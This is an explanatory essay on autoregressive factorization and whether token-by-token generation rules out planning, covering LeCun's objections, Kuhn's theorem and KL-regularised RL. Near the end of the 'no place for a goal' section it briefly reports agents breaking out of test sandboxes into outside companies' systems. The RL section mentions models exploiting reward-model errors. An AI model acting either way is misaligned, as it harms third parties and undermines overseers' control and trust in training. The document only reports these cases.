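# Autoregressive factorization and whether token-by-token generation limits coherent behavior

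## Writing a whole text's probability one token at a time

A language model is a probability distribution over texts, which means that every possible text has a probability and the probabilities add up to one. Most current language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce a text in small pieces, from first to last, with each piece depending on the ones before it. Some researchers hold that a system that writes this way cannot plan, keep a long work consistent or pursue a goal. Others reply that the chain rule, an elementary and undisputed identity of probability theory, lets one write any distribution over whole texts in this piece-by-piece form, including the distribution of texts that a careful planner would write.

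Tokens are usually words or parts of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the common way of choosing them, byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, adds it to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats. The string "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" once d stands for "ab", and then "ede" once e stands for "dc". On large amounts of English text, this expands an initial set of around a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

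The context is the sequence of tokens that the model takes as input when it produces the next one. One run of the network on the context, called a forward pass, yields the next-token distribution, which gives a probability to each token in the vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special end token. (Many systems alter the drawing step, for instance by always taking the most probable token, but what follows concerns unaltered draws.) *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces this approach to Andrey Markov and to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 proposed predicting each character of a text from the few characters before it, using a look-up table instead of a network.

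### The chain rule and its proof

Write P for the probability of a complete text and p for the probability of a single token. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the chain rule reads:

P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) × p(end | x₁ … xₙ)

The upright bar means "given". Each factor is the probability that a next-token distribution gives to the token that comes next in the text, and the last factor is the probability of the text ending there. An autoregressive factorization writes a distribution over texts as a product of this kind, with the tokens taken in a fixed order.

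*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of lecture notes, contains a proof that every language model has this form. It rests on one auxiliary quantity, the prefix probability π. For any opening stretch of text, π is the sum of the probabilities of all complete texts that begin with that stretch. The prefix probability of the empty text is 1, since every text begins with nothing. Now define each factor as a ratio:

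p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = π(x₁ … xₜ) / π(x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

p(end | x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁ … xₙ) / π(x₁ … xₙ)

These ratios are proper probabilities. Any text that begins with a given prefix either stops there or goes on with exactly one next token, so the options at each step share out the whole of the prefix's probability and sum to one. Then multiply:

π(x₁)/1 × π(x₁ x₂)/π(x₁) × … × π(x₁ … xₙ)/π(x₁ … xₙ₋₁) × P(x₁ … xₙ)/π(x₁ … xₙ)

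In the product, each intermediate prefix probability is the numerator of one ratio and the denominator of the next, so it cancels. This leaves P(x₁ … xₙ), the probability of the whole text. A ratio is undefined when the prefix in its denominator has probability zero, but we can assign it any value because an earlier factor of zero already makes the product zero.

The proof holds for any distribution P, whether over shopping lists, proofs, or novels whose last chapter explains the first. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) puts it, the identity "makes no approximation", and modelling begins only when someone replaces the exact factors with a formula that has adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. The theorem guarantees that the factors exist, but not that a particular network can compute them or that training will find them.

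### Three texts worked through

Suppose only three texts are possible: "an apple" with probability 0.4, "a pear" with probability 0.3 and "a plum" with probability 0.3. Each word is one token. One text begins with "an", so the prefix probability of "an" is 0.4. Two begin with "a", so its prefix probability is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. These two numbers are the distribution over the first token. After "a", "pear" and "plum" each have probability 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. After "an", "apple" is certain. After any of the nouns, the end token is certain.

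| Text | Article | Noun, given the article | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| a pear | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| a plum | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |

The 0.6 in the second column, the probability of "a", is the probability that the text will be about a pear plus the probability that it will be about a plum. If "an apple" rose to 0.7 and "a pear" fell to zero, the probability of opening with "an" would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, though nothing about articles would have changed. So the article already depends on the noun, even though the noun comes later. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) build the factors the same way for texts of any bounded length. They start from the probabilities of complete texts and sum out the last token, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. They also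 show that when every text has positive probability, each distribution over whole texts corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions, and vice versa.

Drawing tokens one by one from the exact factors therefore gives every text the same probability as drawing a whole text at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state this as their first fact in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Suppose a hat holds ten slips of paper, four marked "an apple", three "a pear" and three "a plum". Someone who draws a slip and copies it out will write "a pear" in about 300 of 1,000 trials. Someone who draws the article first and then the noun will write "a" in about 600 trials and follow it with "pear" in about half of those, which again makes 300, so counting the finished texts can't show which procedure produced them. The procedures do differ along the way. The first person knows the noun before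 writing anything, while the second, after writing "a", has ruled out the apple but still has to draw pear or plum.

The rule also works in orders other than reading order. One could draw the noun first, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and then add the article that fits it, which has probability 1 each time. The products are the same. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) gives K! valid orderings for K variables, or 3,628,800 for a text of ten tokens. All of them describe the same distribution, although a network that has to learn the factors may do better in one order than in another.

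### Texts of unlimited length

Any probability distribution over finished texts can be factored into next-token distributions. A set of next-token distributions also defines a distribution over finished texts, unless length is unlimited and generation might never stop. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give an example with two tokens, a and b, in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. As long as the text contains only a's, the next token is another a with probability 0.7, a b with probability 0.2, and the end token with probability 0.1. After a b, only more b's can follow. Each step is a valid distribution, but the only texts that end are those with no b, and their probabilities add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.7), or one third. The other two thirds of the probability belongs to sequences that never end.

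Du and colleagues show that giving the end token a nonzero probability at every step is neither necessary nor sufficient to guarantee that generation ends. A model that can stop only at every second position, with probability 0.1 each time, will eventually stop. A model whose end token has probability 1/(eᵗ + 1) at step t can stop at any step, but it finishes only about 70 percent of the time because the probability shrinks too fast. Generation is certain to end exactly when the probability of ending at step t, given that the text has not ended before, either equals one at some step or has an infinite sum over all steps. A probability of 1/(t + 1) also falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the sum is infinite, so generation is certain to end.

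This problem does not affect the models in common use. Du and colleagues prove that every transformer of fixed depth, the architecture behind most current language models, meets the condition. Its internal values stay within fixed bounds however long the text grows, so the end token's probability cannot fall below some positive minimum. One can also set a maximum length and force the end token there, as Blondel and colleagues do.

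### Three meanings of "next-token prediction"

The phrase "next-token prediction" can refer to a way of writing down a probability distribution, training a model, or producing text. Mixing up these meanings causes much confusion.

The factorization above is a way of writing a probability distribution. It applies to any source of text, whether or not a machine is involved, and does not describe how the source works.

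As a way of training, it usually means teacher forcing, a term that Bachmann and Nagarajan credit to Williams and Zipser (1989). The model receives the opening of a real text and predicts the next token. If the training text is "a pear", the model first gives a probability for "a", and then a probability for "pear" after "a". It gets the real "a" as context for the second prediction even if it would have written "an" itself. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. By the chain rule, that sum is the logarithm of the whole text's probability, so teacher forcing scores whole texts, one token at a time. In the fruit example, the exact factors score −1.089 on average, in natural logarithms. A model that wrongly gave "a" and "an" even odds, but was right about the nouns, would score −1.109. With enough data and a flexible enough model,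 the exact factors get the best possible score.

When next-token prediction is used to produce text, it is called the generation loop, or autoregressive generation. No real text is available, so the context fills up with the model's own output. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) points out that this creates a mismatch with training, where the context consists of real tokens.

The chain-rule identity, the training method and the generation loop are separate. Developers commonly follow teacher forcing with reinforcement learning, which updates the model using a reward for the complete response, but the model still generates token by token afterwards. A badly trained model can have poor factors even though good ones exist. Objections to the loop, such as that it offers no way to take back a word, don't apply to the identity.

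### Plan, coherence and goal pursuit

Whether token-by-token generation limits coherent behaviour depends on what counts as coherent behaviour. Defining "planning" as composing the whole text before releasing any of it would decide the question by definition. But a correspondence chess player sends one move at a time, and that doesn't show whether the player has a plan. The definitions here therefore allow output to be released all at once or piece by piece.

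The philosopher Michael Bratman has the most developed account of plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Bratman's plans as typically partial, as commitments that people tend to keep without reconsidering them, and as starting points for working out the means to an end. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) adds that such plans settle questions about the future in advance and filter the options that come up later. If we leave out the human psychology, we can define a plan as a partial specification of later steps that is set before those steps, shapes the steps leading to them, and persists unless something gives cause to change it.

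By this definition, the article example is not yet a case of planning, because a look-up table holding the numbers 0.4 and 0.6 would choose articles perfectly without representing an apple. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a testable criterion. They count a language model as planning without saying so only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model both to produce that word or concept and to write a lead-in that suits it. Their example, similar to the fruit one, is writing "an" before "accountant". They require more than being able to read the later word off the network's internal state, since a model that always printed the same token would pass that test.

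Coherence is a property of a whole course of action. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines it as actions remaining consistent with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it", without drift, forgotten commitments or self-contradiction. Because this representation can evolve, an agent that changes its plan for a reason has not lost coherence. The survey also distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number of tokens a model can take in at once. A system can complete a long task with a short context if it keeps good summaries.

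*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats behaviour as directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for this" predicts the behaviour better than assuming random choice does. In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2 and the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. The measure needs only the probabilities of the choices and their effects, so it can apply to choices of tokens as well as to steps left or right.

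MacDermott and colleagues note that the measure also gives a score of 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese. Using the measure also requires first naming a candidate goal or a range of them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure is possible, because any score reflects only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. They may be right, but a relative notion is enough for asking whether token-by-token generation rules out goal pursuit. A more practical problem, which *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns about, is that an agent that keeps missing a goal may still be pursuing it but lack the ability to reach it.

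## The case that token-by-token output rules out long-range plans

The best-known critic of token-by-token generation is Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) wrote that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and "can't plan their answer". People who agree may have any of four complaints in mind, and one can accept some without accepting the others: errors compound as the answer gets longer, the model never compares finished answers, it can't take back a word, and a system that only chooses the next word has nowhere to store a goal.

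### Errors that multiply

LeCun pictures all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers on some of the branches. Let e be the probability that a newly drawn token leaves the correct part of the tree. The answer survives one token with probability 1 − e, two tokens with probability (1 − e)², and n tokens with probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, half of all answers have gone wrong after 69 tokens, and 87 percent have gone wrong after 200. Cutting e to 0.001 moves the halfway point to 693 tokens, but the share of correct answers still falls exponentially with length. For a model to get a 10,000-token answer right nine times out of ten, e would have to be about 1 in 95,000.

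LeCun set out the argument in social media posts around a debate at New York University. A Japanese notebook page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), preserves them. In the posts, he grants that training, including training on human ratings of answers, can reduce e, but holds that it can't bring e to zero. He proposes making language models non-autoregressive without losing their fluency. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes a 2024 interview in which he gave a reason why e stays above zero. He said developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, perhaps 80 percent of them, but almost all possible prompts lie outside any training set, and the model may produce nonsense in response to those.

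Multiplying n equal factors assumes that each token is equally likely to go wrong, whatever came before it. The Harvard slide gives the formula without qualification, but LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in the Fridman interview. In his slides for a September 2025 seminar, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), he put "assuming independence of errors" beside the formula but still called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

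The argument does not require errors to be independent. Let eₜ be the probability of an error at token t, given that the answer has been correct so far. By the chain rule, the probability that the whole answer is correct is the product of the factors (1 − eₜ). If eₜ never falls below some positive minimum, this product shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Whether real models' errors meet this condition is an empirical question.

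### No comparison of finished answers

A chess player can imagine three moves, follow each one a little way, and compare where they lead before choosing. The generation loop contains no such step. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a growing belief that a next-token predictor is merely an "improv artist", whereas people imagine and revise plans before acting. They trace this informal criticism to LeCun and to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues studied an early version of GPT-4.

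Suppose someone asks for a list of capital cities on rivers, with the number of entries in the first line. A person would draft the list, count the entries and then write the number at the top. A model that doesn't draft has to write the number first, using what it can compute in the forward pass for that token, and the list that follows may not match.

LeCun connects this to the amount of computation. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of computation for every token. He told Fridman that the computation behind an answer therefore depends only on the answer's length, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. People, by contrast, spend longer on harder questions. But by LeCun's own reasoning, a model also gets more computation when it writes more tokens.

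His other complaint is that pure language models don't search for solutions. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that solving a new problem takes one component to propose solutions and another to check them, and that "There's no search in a pure LLM". He knows that developers now have models write many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he considers this a very primitive form of search and no longer counts such systems as pure language models. This narrows his claim considerably, since it now covers a network that only generates tokens in a loop and excludes much of what developers build around one.

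*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes the limit to training instead. It treats chess moves as tokens and a whole game as a sentence, and argues that "solely focusing on predicting the next word caps the potential for intelligence". It proposes adding reinforcement learning and a model of the world, and gives OpenAI's o1 as an example. But o1 also generates one token at a time, so this argument is not an objection to token-by-token output.

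### No way to take back a word

The basic loop cannot delete a token it has already written. In the fruit example, a model that has written "a" can no longer complete the phrase as "an apple", which does no harm if a pear or a plum would do. If "a" was a mistake, the model can continue as though it were right, or add a correction and leave the mistake in the text. A human writer can also cross the word out, or rewrite the first chapter around an idea that came while writing the ninth.

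*Loquacity and Visible Emotion* (2023), a study of ChatGPT as a policy adviser, calls this property "forward-only" and suggests that, though it seems a minor technicality, it could cause some of the most glaring limitations the study found. The researchers had asked ChatGPT about the drawbacks of sequential generation, and needed several questions to get to this one. Their explanation is a conjecture, since observing a limitation in a forward-only system doesn't show that the inability to delete earlier text caused it.

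The model's inability to delete tokens also affects the error formula. In LeCun's tree, an answer that leaves the correct branches cannot return to them. But if a reader accepts an answer that contains "sorry, that should be 17", then the answer never left the correct branches, and e is smaller than a count of mistakes would suggest. The formula poses the greatest problem where nobody can correct a mistake, as when the tokens are commands that send a payment.

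### No place for a goal

At each step the system chooses only a single token, not a paragraph or an outcome in the world. Nothing passes from one step to the next except the context and stored intermediate results, which only save the network from repeating work. A lasting goal would have to persist as the words changed, and on this view there is nothing to hold it. The system would then be a tool, like a calculator, and people would be wrong to treat it as an agent with aims.

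*LS-AR* (2026) presents an engineering version of this objection. It argues that because language models handle their overall objective in the same stream of tokens as the local wording, the objective gradually loses influence to nearby text. It proposes a separate channel that carries a numerical representation of the goal, either fixed or updated as the text goes on. The model is still autoregressive, so if the fix works, the fault lay in how current networks store goals. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar observation, that people usually know their goal before they know the phrasing. It rearranges the training data without changing the network, and reports better results in planning, algorithmic reasoning and story generation. Both proposals try to fix the problem while keeping token-by-token output.

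It is harder to find a named person who goes further and argues that choosing one word at a time makes a language model a tool rather than an agent. LeCun comes closest. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he argued in a late 2025 debate that AI becomes dangerous only if it becomes autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they can't truly plan. He also told Manyika that AI will be a tool "for a long time", but he didn't base that prediction on token-by-token generation. He meant that scientists will keep directing AI systems as supervisors direct doctoral students, even if the systems are smarter than the scientists.

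By October 2026 LeCun had to account for agents that had broken into outside companies' systems, including OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such tests. This is consistent with calling the agents tools, if a tool is something whose goals come from its users, but not with claiming that there is no goal. By the behavioural measure of MacDermott and colleagues, a system that carries a task through the many steps of a break-in can score as goal-directed, whoever set the task.

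### What LeCun would build instead

LeCun's alternative starts from an energy-based model, which gives a single score to a question and a complete answer together. The score is near zero if the answer is good and large if it is bad. To answer a question, the system would search for the answer with the lowest score. It would search among abstract representations of thoughts rather than strings of words, and a decoder would then turn the best one into text. LeCun told Fridman that this decoder could be a simple autoregressive one, so the words could still come out one at a time. He objects to the lack of any optimization before them.

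For action, the corresponding component is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. The system applies it repeatedly to a proposed series of actions, adds up penalties for missing the objective and for breaking safety rules, and looks for the series with the lowest total. For long tasks, LeCun wants the system to plan at several levels. His usual example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top level of the plan is to reach the airport and catch a plane, the next is to find a taxi, and lower levels include getting out of the chair. He told Fridman that nobody yet knew how to train a system to learn suitable levels.

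LeCun would train world models with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict a summary of what comes next and to ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet just out of view. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, contrasts agents that plan with a world model and agents based on language models, which he says go straight from a situation to an action with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". That claim is about what happens inside the networks, so the fact that they output one token at a time can't settle it. The world model in the same slides is also autoregressive, predicting each state from the one before.

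LeCun's emphasis has changed. In 2024 he listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things autoregressive models were not good for. In the 2026 slides he leaves out the (1 − e)ⁿ formula and asks why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table. In Seoul that October, he said that next-word prediction does very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that the real world is much less predictable, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report. His conclusion has stayed the same. In May 2025 he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and in the 2026 slides he advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs. Investors have given AMI Labs more than $1 billion to try the alternative, according to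 Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

In the debate that The Decoder reported, LeCun faced Adam Brown, who leads a research group on Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Pioneer Works, the host, released the recording, *Do LLMs Understand?*, in December 2025. Brown compared next-token training to evolution, in which a rule as simple as "leave more offspring" produced great complexity at a large enough scale. He pointed out that models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that studies of their internal circuits suggest pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. LeCun replied that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite, while a video has endless possible continuations. He added that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as the largest models get from text, and has learned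 far more about the physical world from it.

Brown's analogy is a good argument against the idea that a simple training rule can produce only simple behaviour. It can't show that a given ability has emerged, so he needs the Olympiad results for that. LeCun's reply is about video and physical skill, so it does little to weaken Brown's claim about text.

### The premise each argument needs

The four arguments have different targets, and each needs a premise that the bare fact of token-by-token output doesn't supply.

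| Argument | Target | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Errors multiply | The output loop, with an error rate that depends on training | The chance of a fatal error at each token stays above a fixed minimum, and later tokens can't repair the damage |
| No comparison of finished answers | Present networks, or their training in the *Tutorial*'s version | Planning requires an explicit search, and neither the network's internal computation nor the text it writes can do the job |
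| No taking back a word | The output format | Good long texts require erasing, so that neither preparation beforehand nor correction afterwards is enough |
| No place for a goal | The output format in the "tool" version; present networks or training in the engineering versions | A lasting goal needs a store of its own, and can't persist through the context and what the network computes from it |

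## The case that any planner can be written as a next-token predictor

The usual reply to these objections is that writing tokens in order can't by itself rule out planning, because the chain rule applies to text written by planners too. A novelist might draft a mystery in private, decide on the third attempt that the gardener did it, go back to add a muddy boot to chapter two, and then publish. If each novel she might have published has some probability, the published text has an exact next-token distribution at every point, and her habits of plotting and revision determine the boot's probability. A machine that sampled tokens from those distributions would produce each possible novel exactly as often as she would.

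Suppose a writer draws one of the ten slips of paper from the hat. If it reads "an apple", she discards that draft, draws again from all ten slips and keeps the second result. She publishes "an apple" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and "a pear" and "a plum" with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 each. A next-token predictor matches her if it opens with "a" 84 percent of the time and then picks pear or plum at even odds. Discarding the first draft raises the probability of "a" from 0.60 to 0.84, even though that draft never appears in the output. Someone who didn't know about the draft could estimate these probabilities by collecting many of her finished texts, keeping those that begin with a given prefix and counting what comes next.

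Bachmann and Nagarajan call this argument the "chain-rule-of-probability defense". They find it clever because it works for any imaginable distribution, as long as the predictor has enough context, memory and computation. It also covers systems that don't write in order. The proof in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* applies to globally normalized models, which score whole texts and divide each score by the total. LeCun's proposed system would search for the best answer before putting it into words, but its answers would also have exact next-token distributions. The form of the output therefore can't distinguish his system from the design he criticizes.

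### Plans that have to deal with the world

Unlike a novelist, who publishes once, an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again, so a full plan for it has to cover situations that may never arise. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved the corresponding result for this case in 1953, as a theorem about games.

*Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) compares two ways a player in a game can randomize. In a mixed strategy, the player draws a complete plan at random before the game starts and then follows it. The plan names a move for every situation in which the player might have to choose. In a behaviour strategy, the player makes a fresh random choice at each decision. By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall, who never forgets a move or anything learned during the game, can replace any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy that gives every course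 of play the same probability, whatever the other players do.

Suppose a car seller secretly chooses a plan before talking to a buyer. With probability 0.5, the plan is to ask $9,000 and refuse to go lower. With probability 0.25, it is to ask $9,000 but come down to $8,000 if the buyer balks, and with probability 0.25, it is to ask $8,000 from the start. A second seller has no plan and decides during the conversation, asking $9,000 with probability 0.75 and $8,000 otherwise. If the buyer balks at $9,000, this seller holds firm with probability 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds, and otherwise comes down to $8,000. The chance that the second seller asks $9,000 and holds firm when the buyer balks is therefore 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, the same as for the first seller. The probabilities of the other outcomes also match, so a buyer could not tell the two sellers apart from how the sale went.

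The general rule for the second kind of seller is:

p(move | history) = probability of the plans that fit the player's moves so far and make this move next / probability of the plans that fit the player's moves so far

This is the ratio of prefix probabilities again, with plans in place of texts. In *Games with Missing Information*, a lecture at TU Dresden, Strass (2026) proves the theorem by multiplying these ratios, so that each numerator cancels the next denominator, as in the chain rule. The buyer can't see the plan, so the chance of balking after hearing $9,000 is the same for both sellers, and the buyer's behaviour drops out of the calculation. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) extends the theorem to chance events by treating dice and shuffled cards as one more player with fixed probabilities. For a language model agent, the tokens it writes are its moves, and the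 user's messages and tool results are the other players' moves.

The two strategies produce the same outcomes, but they can differ in how the player's choices on separate branches are linked. In one of Strass's games, the opponent goes left or right, and the player then answers with A or B on the left, or with C or D on the right. Suppose the player draws one of two plans at even odds: "A on the left, C on the right" or "B on the left, D on the right". The equivalent behaviour strategy flips a fair coin after the opponent moves, which amounts to giving each of the four possible combinations a probability of one quarter, including "A on the left, D on the right". A single game never goes both left and right, so watching play can't reveal the difference. Someone who could rewind the game and try the other branch while the player kept to the same plan would find that A always goes with C.

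A behaviour strategy, which decides move by move, also takes far fewer numbers to write down than a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each complete plan. By Strass's count, a player with two possible moves at each of ten decision points has up to 1,024 complete plans, so a mixed strategy needs up to 1,024 probabilities. A behaviour strategy needs at most 20.

Real planners don't know every situation they will meet, so arguably nobody has a complete plan in this sense. *Kuhn’s Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) extends the result to games in which players start out unaware of some possible actions and may discover them during play, so they can make only a partial plan at the start. The equivalence still holds if the player has perfect recall and doesn't invent a false account of how the game reached its current point.

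### When the history is cut off

A two-move example in *Games in Extensive Form*, a set of NYU lecture slides, shows why perfect recall is essential. A player goes left or right, forgets which, and then goes left or right again. The secret plan is to go left twice or right twice, at even odds. Without a plan, the player has to make the second choice with the same probabilities whatever the first one was. The moves are then certain to match only if the player always goes left or always goes right, and neither gives even odds. If the player flips a coin each time, the moves differ in half of all games. A secret plan avoids this by serving as a memory, since a player who knows the plan is "left twice" can infer that the first move was left.

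The same thing happens in the fruit example if the model's input doesn't include the article when it picks the noun. It writes "an" with probability 0.4 and follows it with "pear" or "plum" with probability 0.6, and it writes "a" with probability 0.6 and follows it with "apple" with probability 0.4. As a result, 48 percent of its phrases are ungrammatical, even though each word appears as often as it should.

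Remembering one's own moves isn't enough for perfect recall either. In a game given by Strass, a player remembers answering with A but forgets which of the opponent's moves it answered. Foo and Schipper point out that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks leave out: if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour (move-by-move) strategy, the game must have perfect recall. So in any game without perfect recall, at least one mixed strategy has no move-by-move equivalent.

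For a language model, the corresponding danger is a text longer than its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The next token can then depend only on the tokens still inside the window. Blondel and colleagues set this case aside because most current models have windows much longer than the responses they write. That seems reasonable for a single answer but less so for an agent that works for days. Losing earlier tokens does no harm, though, if the remaining ones include a good note of what was lost, just as the forgetful player can make the second move match the first by writing "left" on one hand after the first move.

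### A reward on the last word changes the first

So far the planner's goal has been implicit in the distribution P. Reinforcement learning makes it explicit, because developers give each finished response a score, the reward R, and train the model to increase it. They usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward typically comes from another trained network, so a model trained without the penalty may find responses that exploit that network's errors.

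The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the texts that the new model writes and average the logarithm of the new probability divided by the reference probability. The divergence is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. Training then tries to maximize the average reward minus this penalty. Among all possible distributions over texts, the best is:

p*(text) = p_ref(text) × exp(R(text)) / Z

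Here p_ref is the reference model's probability, and Z is the sum of p_ref × exp(R) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best, solve the formula for R and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes ln Z − KL(p, p*), which is largest when p equals p*, because only then is the divergence zero. (A penalty twice as strong would halve R in the formula.)

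If the three-text distribution is the reference model and only "a plum" is rewarded, with R = ln 4, then the weight of that text is multiplied by exp(ln 4) = 4.

| Text | Reference probability | exp(R) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| a pear | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| a plum | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.63 |

The products add up to Z = 1.9. The new probability of opening with "a" is (0.3 + 1.2) / 1.9, or 0.79, up from 0.60. After "a", the probability of "plum" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The model gets the reward only at the last word, and none for its choice of article, but "a" becomes more likely because "plum" can follow "a" and not "an". Real training works similarly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward usually comes at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens.

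A short-sighted model adjusts only the probability of the rewarded word. It keeps "a" at 0.60 and then writes "plum" with probability 0.8, so it produces "plum" in 48 percent of texts instead of 63 percent. It scores 0.55 on the training objective, 0.09 below the optimum of 0.64, because it doesn't adjust the article to make the rewarded noun more likely.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior over texts, and the statement "this text is optimal" is evidence that is four times as likely if the text is about a plum. The posterior is p*. On this view, the model raises the probability of "a" because evidence about the whole text also changes which earlier tokens are likely. Pursuing a goal then means predicting, one token at a time, what a successful text would look like.

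### From a score for the whole text to a score for the next token

Blondel and colleagues turn this into a general translation between energy-based and autoregressive models. They first posted the work in December 2025, revised it in May 2026 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Like LeCun, they score whole answers, but they flip the sign so that a higher score R is better. To get probabilities, they take the exponential of each answer's score and divide it by the sum of the exponentials for all possible answers.

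The first step is to split R into local scores r, one for each token in its context, that add up to R. If R has no natural split, one can give the whole score to the end token and zero to all the others. The autoregressive model needs a different quantity, q, which measures how good a token is when one also counts what can follow it:

q(context, token) = r(context, token) + V(context with the token added)

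V(context) = ln of the sum of exp(q(context, token)) over all possible next tokens

p(token | context) = exp(q(context, token) − V(context))

Nothing can follow the end token, so its q is just r. V is the soft value of a context, the logarithm of the total weight of all its continuations. The q of a token depends on the V of the next context, so the calculation has to start from the ends of all possible texts and work backwards.

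Blondel and colleagues also give a version with a reference model, which fits the plum example. Each continuation's weight is its reference probability times the exponential of its reward. After "a", the weights are 0.5 × 1 for "pear" and 0.5 × 4 for "plum". They total 2.5, so the soft value of "a" is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. After "an", only "apple" can follow, with a weight of 1, so the soft value of "an" is 0. Multiplying the articles' original probabilities by these totals gives 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 for "a" and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for "an". The new probability of "a" is therefore 1.5 / 1.9, or about 0.79, as before. A model can thus choose the right article without drafting any phrases, provided that it already has the soft value of 0.92.

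The value is "soft" because it approximates the highest reward still available. If the reward for the plum were 10, the average reward after "a" would be 5 and the highest would be 10, while the soft value would be about 9.3. A prefix with one excellent continuation and many poor ones can therefore have a high soft value, as long as the excellent one isn't too improbable.

Converting an autoregressive model into an energy-based one is easier: subtracting the soft value of the next context from q gives r. When the next-token log-probabilities of a whole text are added together, every soft value cancels except the one at the start, which is the logarithm of the total by which the energy-based model divides. So every autoregressive model has an energy-based counterpart with exactly the same distribution over texts, and vice versa.

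The equation for q is the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, with contexts as the states and tokens as the actions. Solving it generally takes repeated approximation, because an agent can return to a state it has visited. A text never returns to an earlier context, since each token makes it longer, so one backward sweep gives the exact answer. Blondel and colleagues also show that the choice of next token depends only on the next local score and future scores, because the score already accumulated multiplies the weight of every option equally and cancels.

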